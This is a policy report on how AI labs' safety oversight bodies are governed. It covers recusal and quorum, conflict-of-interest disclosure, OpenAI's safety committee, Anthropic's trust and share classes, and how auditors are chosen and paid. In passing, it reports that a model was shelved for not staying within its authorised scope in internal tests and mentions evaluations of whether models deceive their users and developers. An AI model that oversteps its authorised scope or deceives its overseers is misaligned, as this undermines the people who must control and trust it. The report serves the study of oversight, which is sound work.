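Christiano left Anthropic's trust in 2024 to take a government job, but in 2026 he combined a government job with a seat at OpenAI. His government role is now narrower, which makes recusal more workable. But his company role is stronger, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees elect directors. In his personal statement, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI and CAISI could apply this standard to his recusal by publishing its full terms and listing the matters he has stayed out of, without confidential details. They could also disclose whether he still has any equity from his employment at OpenAI, which ended in 2021.

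### When recusals leave too few members

Recusal becomes risky on a small committee. Suppose a lab safety board has five members, needs three for a quorum (the minimum number who must take part), and decides by a majority of those voting:

| Members recused | Members left | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | A majority of the board decides |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | A 2–2 tie is possible |
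| 2 | 3 | 2 | Two of the five members can decide |
| 3 | 2 | None possible | The board has no quorum |

If each member had a one-in-five chance of a conflict on each matter, independently of the others, the board would be down to three members on about 20 percent of matters and would lose its quorum on another 6 percent. If the chance were two in five, these figures would rise to about 35 and 32 percent. In practice, members tend to have conflicts on the same matters, because a rule that affects every AI developer creates a conflict for everyone with a tie to any of them.

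A board that loses its quorum can neither approve a release nor vote to stop one. The release can't go ahead if the company needs the board's approval, but otherwise it goes ahead by default. A board that only has the power to halt releases therefore needs a rule that postpones a release until enough members can vote.

Recusals can also reverse a decision. Suppose three members want to halt a release and two want to allow it. If two of the three cautious members have ties to a competitor and withdraw, the board allows the release by two votes to one. A developer could try to force a critical member's recusal by offering that member's laboratory a research grant, so members should not accept new ties to affected companies during their terms.

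Requiring three votes for any decision on a five-member board, however many members withdraw, prevents two people from deciding for all five. But it also makes deadlock more likely, so the board needs alternates to replace recused members. The authority that appoints the members should appoint the alternates in advance and fix the order in which they serve. Otherwise someone could pick a sympathetic substitute for each case. Alternates need the same conflict checks as members and enough access to information to vote competently at short notice.

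A body can also use an expert with a conflict as a non-voting adviser. The expert explains the evidence and answers questions, then leaves before the members deliberate. This keeps much of the expertise but also some of the influence, since a persuasive expert can sway the members without voting. The members should have the expert's advice in writing and also hear from someone without the conflict.

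Cooling-off periods reduce the number of recusals by keeping people off the body, or out of certain matters, for a time after they leave a company. American ethics rules generally bar new federal officials for one year from matters in which a former employer is a party, unless the agency authorises them to take part. A similar period after a member leaves the oversight body makes it harder to use lenient decisions to win a job at a company the body oversees. Long periods have a drawback in AI because knowledge of the latest models goes out of date quickly. Waiting also doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by shares that a former employee still owns.

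### Disclosure and its side effects

Disclosure is the least disruptive remedy, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. The body loses almost no expertise, since everyone keeps their seats and votes, but every interest stays in place. Disclosure works only if it changes what members do or helps the audience correct for members' bias.

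Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this happens. They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a series of jars and paid them more for more accurate estimates. Before estimating, the students saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from other students who had examined it up close.

The researchers paid some of the advisers according to how accurate the estimators were. They paid the rest according to how high the estimators went, which gave these advisers a reason to exaggerate. Some estimators learned about this incentive and others did not. The approximate averages were:

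| What advisers earned more for | Advisers' advice | Estimators' answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

The incentive to exaggerate raised the advice by about $4, and disclosing the incentive raised it by about another $4. Estimators who knew about the incentive guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 for those who did not. But this extra discount was smaller than the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

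Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect their audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to be biased, since the audience knows what to expect. Don Moore concluded that policy should look more at eliminating conflicts, not just disclosing them, in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*.

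Unlike members of an oversight body, the students in this experiment had no professional reputation at stake, and nobody could punish them for bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms might reduce its perverse effects. But they criticise the experiments with encouraging results, because many made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. A safety expert with a conflict is more likely to believe her own advice, which makes the bias much harder for an audience to spot.

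Reputation does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. It concludes that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is a doubtful safeguard in AI oversight because the developer is often the auditor's paying client and may prefer a lenient auditor.

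Disclosure works better when the audience has something to compare the advice with. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments in which people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. A note in an appendix that an evaluator has received money from the developer gives readers no idea how far to adjust the evaluator's conclusion. An oversight body could publish that evaluator's assessment alongside one from an expert without the conflict.

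Disclosure can also help when experts are free to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. The coin-jar advisers had no such choice, because the researchers assigned their pay, but people who might join an AI oversight body often do. An academic may refuse a consultancy from a developer if the body will publish the company's name and the fee. The body should therefore announce its disclosure rules well before it starts recruiting.

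## Deciding who appoints, removes and overrules a lab safety board

A lab safety board's independence depends on who controls its membership and powers. Even if its members have no conflicts of interest, the board can end up doing what the company wants if the company can replace them, leave seats empty or rewrite their powers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given formal power to people who are supposed to put safety ahead of profit, but they have very different rules on who holds that power and who can take it away.

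### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, under a structure Altman had helped design. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned after five days, and of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

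The board lost even though its legal powers never changed. It could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the staff stay or the investors keep paying, and without them it would have had little left to govern. The case is imperfect evidence about how safety boards work, because the directors never publicly tied the dismissal to a particular danger and gave the staff little reason to support them. A board that could point to a failed safety test might have held out for longer.

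### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were then Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26 percent of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop the change. They agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments about OpenAI's governance.

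Under those commitments, the foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The SSC remains a committee of the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information the directors receive. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

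These are strong powers, but the foundation and OpenAI Group have mostly the same directors. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, were also directors of OpenAI Group. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, one of them the SSC's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 helped meet that promise a month before the deadline, since he is not a director of OpenAI Group.

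D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were directors of both bodies in 2025. If they are still on the SSC with Kolter and Christiano, three of its five members also sit on the board of the company they oversee, enough to outvote the other two. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters helps, but it does not remove the pressure on them, because a director who has approved a revenue forecast knows what a delay would cost.

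The foundation's board also appoints the SSC's members. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on that board, so he has a say in who oversees him. A simple improvement would be to bar OpenAI employees from voting on the committee's membership and to require that most of its members hold no seat on the company's board.

It is unclear whether the SSC has ever used its power to halt a release. Kolter told AP in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, management makes the release decision and the committee can review it, so a release can go ahead without a committee vote.

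Two OpenAI decisions in 2026 would have been good tests of a safety board's authority. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, the highest in its safety policy. The company began releasing it two days after announcing this, with limits on who could use its full cyber abilities. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

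The SSC's part in either decision is unclear. The committee may have ordered the second model's delay, or management may have decided on it before the committee needed to act. The difference matters a great deal for judging the SSC's independence, since a company can reverse a cancellation it chose on its own. OpenAI could settle the question without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the date of each SSC review, the result of the vote and any conditions the committee imposed.

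The agreements with the attorneys general back the SSC with promises to someone outside the company, which few lab safety boards have. These agreements are not permanent. One expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. Both attorneys general are elected politicians, and their successors may care less about AI safety or more about keeping a large company happy. Even so, OpenAI would need to persuade two public officials to change the terms, which is harder than persuading its own board.

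### How Anthropic's trust fills its seats

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they do not gain when the share price rises, unlike most of the people who could overrule them.

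Letting trustees choose who serves on the trust keeps managers and investors from voting on its members. But trustees may choose people who think as they do, and annual terms give a majority a yearly chance to drop a dissenter. Longer, staggered terms would protect dissenters better. The trust may also have selection rules that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when LessWrong user loops (2026) described the company's arrangements in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, shortly before its stock market listing. The piece also identifies references to an unpublished voting agreement that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

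The trust has had trouble keeping its seats full. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined. By the summer Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Cuéllar was not among them. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, which left one seat empty.

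Kingston thought the trust was well equipped to deal with foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so with the danger that people lose control of AI. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs adds scientific expertise and advises the government on national security. But the trust has not replaced Christiano with another AI safety specialist, and its members may struggle to tell whether a director they appoint is asking the right questions about a model.

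The trust was also slow to use its main power. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Jay Kreps resigned 38 days later, on May 22, which by loops's count left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The seat was still vacant on October 7, more than four months later.

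Outsiders could not be sure which directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in February. Because no other seat was available to Liddell, loops inferred that the trust had appointed him, while Kingston came to think Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as a trust appointee. A company that wants credit for an independent board should at least publish who appointed each member.

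### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic rewrote its governance rules in 2026 for its stock market listing. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a new class of shares that would give its founders control of most corporate votes. Anthropic then described the arrangement in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

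Anthropic priced the shares in its initial public offering at $83 on November 18, and trading began the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate voting power from ownership:

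| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9 percent of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
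| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

General votes cover matters put to all shareholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and has no say over the other three. The founders' 50.1 percent does not count towards the trust's four seats. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two powers together as if they were shares of one vote, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

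Each founder who remains in Founder LLC, the founders' company, has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore direct a majority of all general votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela need the support of two others to do so. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If a candidate receives 60 percent of the Class A votes, the candidate also receives 60 percent of the Class F votes, so public shareholders in effect decide. Deadlock should be rare when seven founders vote yes or no, but six could split three to three.

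The founders' Class F share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. After the Class F share expires, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. These staggered elections would slow down anyone trying to take over the board by buying shares.

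The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's reason for the arrangement, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This reason has some merit, because Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the sale price, and their Class N shares give them almost no votes with which to demand faster releases. They may still have influence because Anthropic needs a great deal of computing power. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

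The founders have large financial interests of their own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the amended prospectus attributes between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares to each of them, though the figures include some options and other rights that are not yet shares. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion per founder. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion. Giving away equity would not reduce the Class F share, so the founders' financial conflict could become smaller while their control stayed the same.

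The prospectus warns that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to CNBC reporting cited in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The warning addresses investors who worry that the founders will sacrifice profit for safety. People concerned about safety have the opposite worry, and the voting rules make it hard for outsiders to correct the founders in either case.

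### The exemption and the safety committee

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, exempts a "controlled company" from some of its independence rules. A controlled company is one in which a single person or group can elect most of the directors, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects a majority. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its board nominations and corporate governance committee, which would normally consist only of independent directors.

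Because of the independent trust's power, an executive sits on a committee that the usual rules would have closed to her. This may matter little for the trust's four seats if the trustees search for candidates themselves, but it would matter more if they were busy and relied on a list the committee drew up. Financial Express reports that most of Anthropic's directors and all the members of its audit and pay committees are independent, so the company has not used the exemption as widely as it could.

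Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust appointed, according to loops's reading. Neither has a background in AI safety research. Two members is also very few, because if one withdraws over a conflict of interest, the other must judge alone. It is unclear whether the committee can stop a release by itself, as OpenAI's SSC can, or only advise the full board.

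### Who wins when the trust and the founders disagree

The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors with its single share, however the founders vote. The founders decide who holds the other three seats, even if the trust objects, as long as four of them agree. Neither side can take a seat from the other, so a complete break between them would leave the board divided four to three in the trust's favour.

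That majority depends on every seat being full and on the trust's directors voting together. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the *authorised* board, meaning the number of seats and not the number of people in them. The possible results of a vote in which the two groups disagree are:

| Situation | For the trust's position | Against | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All seats full, each group united | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
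| One trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | A tie |
| One trust-appointed director sides with the founders' directors | 3 | 4 | The founders' directors win |

Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its basic legal document) gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, according to loops. During the months when the trust left Kreps's seat empty, Dario Amodei, the executive whom the board is supposed to oversee, could therefore have settled any question on which it split three to three, unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new certificate keeps this rule, the trust needs to fill a vacancy within days, which it could do by appointing a reserve director in advance.

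The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They have to work through the directors they appoint. Suppose the trustees think Amodei is about to release a dangerous model and want the board to replace him. If all four of their directors agree, the motion passes by at least four votes to three. If one refuses, it fails by three to four. The trustees can then remove that director, elect someone who agrees with them and have the board vote again.

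With one of the trust's seats vacant, the result would depend on whether Amodei could vote on his own dismissal. If he could, the board would split three to three and the motion would fail. If he had to withdraw, it could pass by three votes to two. A company should decide in advance whether chief executives may vote on their own dismissal, because directors are unlikely to agree on this during a crisis.

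The founders' 50.1 percent would not let them reinstate Amodei, because shareholders elect directors and the directors choose the chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board in one of their three seats, where he would remain a critic of his successor. To reinstate him, they would need to win over a trust-appointed director or defeat the trust.

In 2023 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. On paper, a majority of Anthropic's directors could today dismiss the chief executive against investors' wishes, so his assurance does not hold if that is what he meant. Such a dismissal might not last, however, because Anthropic's staff also hold shares and might side with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's staff did.

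In a dispute over the trust itself, the trust may lose. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. According to Popular AI, employees' Class E shares vote on "specified protections", which fits his reading. But this is one commentator's interpretation of a long legal document, and his summary leaves out how many votes are required and whether overruling the trust includes ending it.

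If he is right, the trust's majority on the board lasts only as long as the founders or the employees accept it. The two groups would be most likely to unite against the trust if it removed a popular chief executive or halted an important model, which is when its independence would matter most. Both groups would also have a lot of money at stake in the vote. At OpenAI, about nine in ten employees sided with Altman, and a similar share at Anthropic would probably satisfy any threshold for an employee vote.

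### Whether shareholders can still end the trust

Before the listing, the main threat to the trust came from investors. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a Harvard law paper comparing the two companies found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Earlier reports put the final threshold at 85 percent.

loops could not find such a power in the company's certificate as it stood in early October. The certificate did allow the trust's share to become an ordinary share, but only with the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. He or she concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement, and expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the sale. It therefore remains unclear whether the 85 percent threshold survived the listing. The sections of the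 prospectus on governance structure and capital stock, and the trust agreement if Anthropic publishes it, are the places to check.

If ending the trust still took 85 percent of general votes and the Class F votes counted, the founders' new share would move the power to end it from a broad group of investors to an alliance that has to include the founders. Public shareholders control at most 49.9 percent, so they could never end the trust without the founders. The founders could not do it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares would supply some of these.

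If the threshold excluded the founders' votes, as a careful designer might want, the public shareholders could still end the trust by themselves. A few words in a legal document determine whether those votes count, which is a good reason to publish it in full.

### The case against the trust and the case for a failsafe

The online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the critics' argument before the listing. Anthropic often cites the trust as a reason to believe the company will put safety ahead of profit. But Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, and stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The post concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

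Anthropic has since disclosed much more, and public investors now have too few votes to control the company, so the argument now applies to the founders instead. There is still no public record of the trust forcing the company to do something its founders opposed. It has appointed experienced directors, and there is no sign that the founders objected to any of them. If the trust always agrees with the founders, it may be doing its job well because they are acting responsibly, or it may be avoiding a fight it would lose.

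The lawyers who designed the trust argued that someone has to be able to stop the trustees too. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which they wrote, presents the stockholder supermajority as a check on the trustees' actions and a protection for stockholders. The five trustees choose their own successors, own no shares and answer to no voters, so if they became careless, captured or mistaken, the company would have no other way to replace them. The designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and the required majority was to grow as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful.

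This is a good argument for having a failsafe, but not for giving it to people with a stake in the company. Trustees might take bribes, stop attending meetings or try to run the company for a political cause. An outsider with no shares, such as a court or a state attorney general, could judge whether they had done so. A shareholder or founder is better placed to notice the problem but has a strong reason to see misconduct in any decision that costs money.

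A better design would divide the power to overrule the trustees. Founders and employees could start the process by a large majority vote, and an outside authority would then have to agree that the trustees had breached their duties. The trust's decision would stand in the meantime, so nobody could end the trust to get a delayed model released. The company would also publish the reasons. These rules would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, since no legal rule can stop employees from resigning, but they would make an attack on the trust slower and more visible.

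Anthropic has some other protections. Under the certificate that loops examined, the company must give the trust advance notice of any transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of its shares, so the trustees have time to act through their directors. If someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But they would have plenty of discretion, because they may also weigh stockholders' financial interests.

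OpenAI's committee has more direct power, and the promises to the attorneys general give outsiders some power over the company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent as individuals, since they neither sit on the company's board nor own its shares. The Harvard paper rated Anthropic's model the better of the two but considered the tension between mission and profit unresolved in both. It was published before the founders received their new voting power. A company designing a new board could combine the two approaches, with members the company does not choose, direct power to halt releases, and a public authority that must approve any change to the rules.

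### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no comparable body with known power over their leaders. Google DeepMind has internal safety councils, but their members are its own staff. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021.

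Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and its Oversight Board has no say over the release of AI models. Meta's history shows the risk of leaving warnings to shareholders who cannot win a vote. Activist shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

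xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026 under an arrangement that concentrated power in Elon Musk. The parent companies of all three developers signed the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for a board committee on AI safety, but the accord is voluntary. A committee that Musk or Zuckerberg can fill and dismiss would give outsiders little assurance beyond their trust in the man himself.

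## Deciding who chooses and pays the auditors

A company whose leaders control its safety board can still hire outsiders to check its work. In most industries, companies choose their own auditors, pay them and decide whether to rehire them. An auditor who reports a problem therefore risks losing the client, while one known to be lenient can expect more work.

Laws often respond by banning fees that depend on the auditor's findings, but such a ban doesn't remove the incentive to please a client for repeat business. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one AI developer, which renews the contract 90 percent of the time after a favourable report and 50 percent of the time after a critical one. If the auditor always reports favourably, it can expect to make about $5 million before the developer drops it. One critical report lowers the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points,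 which costs the auditor about $2 million on average, even though the fee for that report is the same either way. The auditor may be influenced without ever doing this calculation, because people can favour a client without noticing.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of a different arrangement is a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India with three of the country's five most polluted rivers. They describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

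Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The court had added safeguards that would look reasonable in an AI law. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

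The system still produced unreliable information, as the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, cost the auditor about 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported.

All 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat entered the experiment. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, in which each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random. For each plant, the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.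 Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when or where they would happen.

In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The researchers sent the same engineering colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors there had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

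| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution when a plant had not chosen it, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

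Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

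The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many started far above the limit. Better audits changed behaviour at these plants because the regulator was most likely to act on an honest report about them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit.

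### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone occasionally checks the results. If nobody checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still take a bribe. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is not set, the price can fall until auditors cannot afford to take the samples.

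The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks, is weaker. Reported pollution at the new-system plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently had an audit back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check.

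The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because it has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, and a second team can take another sample. An AI auditor often has to judge whether safeguards are good enough, so two honest teams could disagree. Relying on judgement also makes it easier for an auditor to please the client, so who chooses and pays auditors matters at least as much in AI as in Gujarat.

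### Rating agencies and the American reforms of 2002

Finance has much longer experience with auditors whose clients pay them, and most of its reforms have left that arrangement in place. Companies usually pay the credit rating agencies that rate their debt. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by debt issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got agencies to require payment in advance. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but the issuer still chose the agency.

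The collapse of the energy company Enron led Congress to reform company audits in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The act restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It also inspects a selection of audits, roughly as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

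Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to go further and make companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not, and companies kept the right to choose and pay their auditors. As of 2013, in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### The rules AI auditors want

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. The paper also recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good the audits are. Either the new body or these assessments could provide something like back-checks, as long as the checkers could examine the AI models directly instead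 of relying on the auditors' paperwork.

Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about the choice of auditor. They propose standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would stop a developer from offering one auditor six weeks and full access and another three days with the public product, but the developer could still pick the auditor it expected to be most lenient. The paper says that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need to be explored, but it does not make any of them a condition of a valid audit. It would also let auditors set their own tests and widen an audit when new problems appear, while giving companies a chance to correct factual errors.

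The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness in outside evaluations. Any such standard has to deal with evaluators who own shares in AI companies, often because they used to work for one. Disclosure alone would not remove that conflict, and a ban that covered only the audited company would still let someone with shares in OpenAI gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. A sound rule would bar anyone with a direct stake in any frontier developer from working on an audit, and would apply to the audit firm, the staff on the audit and their households.

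Companies keep more discretion in their own account of outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body for frontier developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or supplement internal teams' work "where appropriate", and the developer decides when that is.

### How METR and Apollo Research get money and access

METR says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donations cover its costs, though developers have given it free access to models and computing credits. But it still needs the companies' permission to test a model before release. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post, a condition it said applied to none of its other published reports. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot know what a report would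 have contained if the company had not had to approve it.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users and developers, received early grants from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator that refuses company money can therefore still depend on someone with a stake in a developer, so it should name its large donors and disclose their holdings in AI companies.

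Auditors that depend on a developer for access can still criticize its models. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice when it released a later version. But Anthropic could have chosen not to invite Apollo, or invited it only after fixing the problem.

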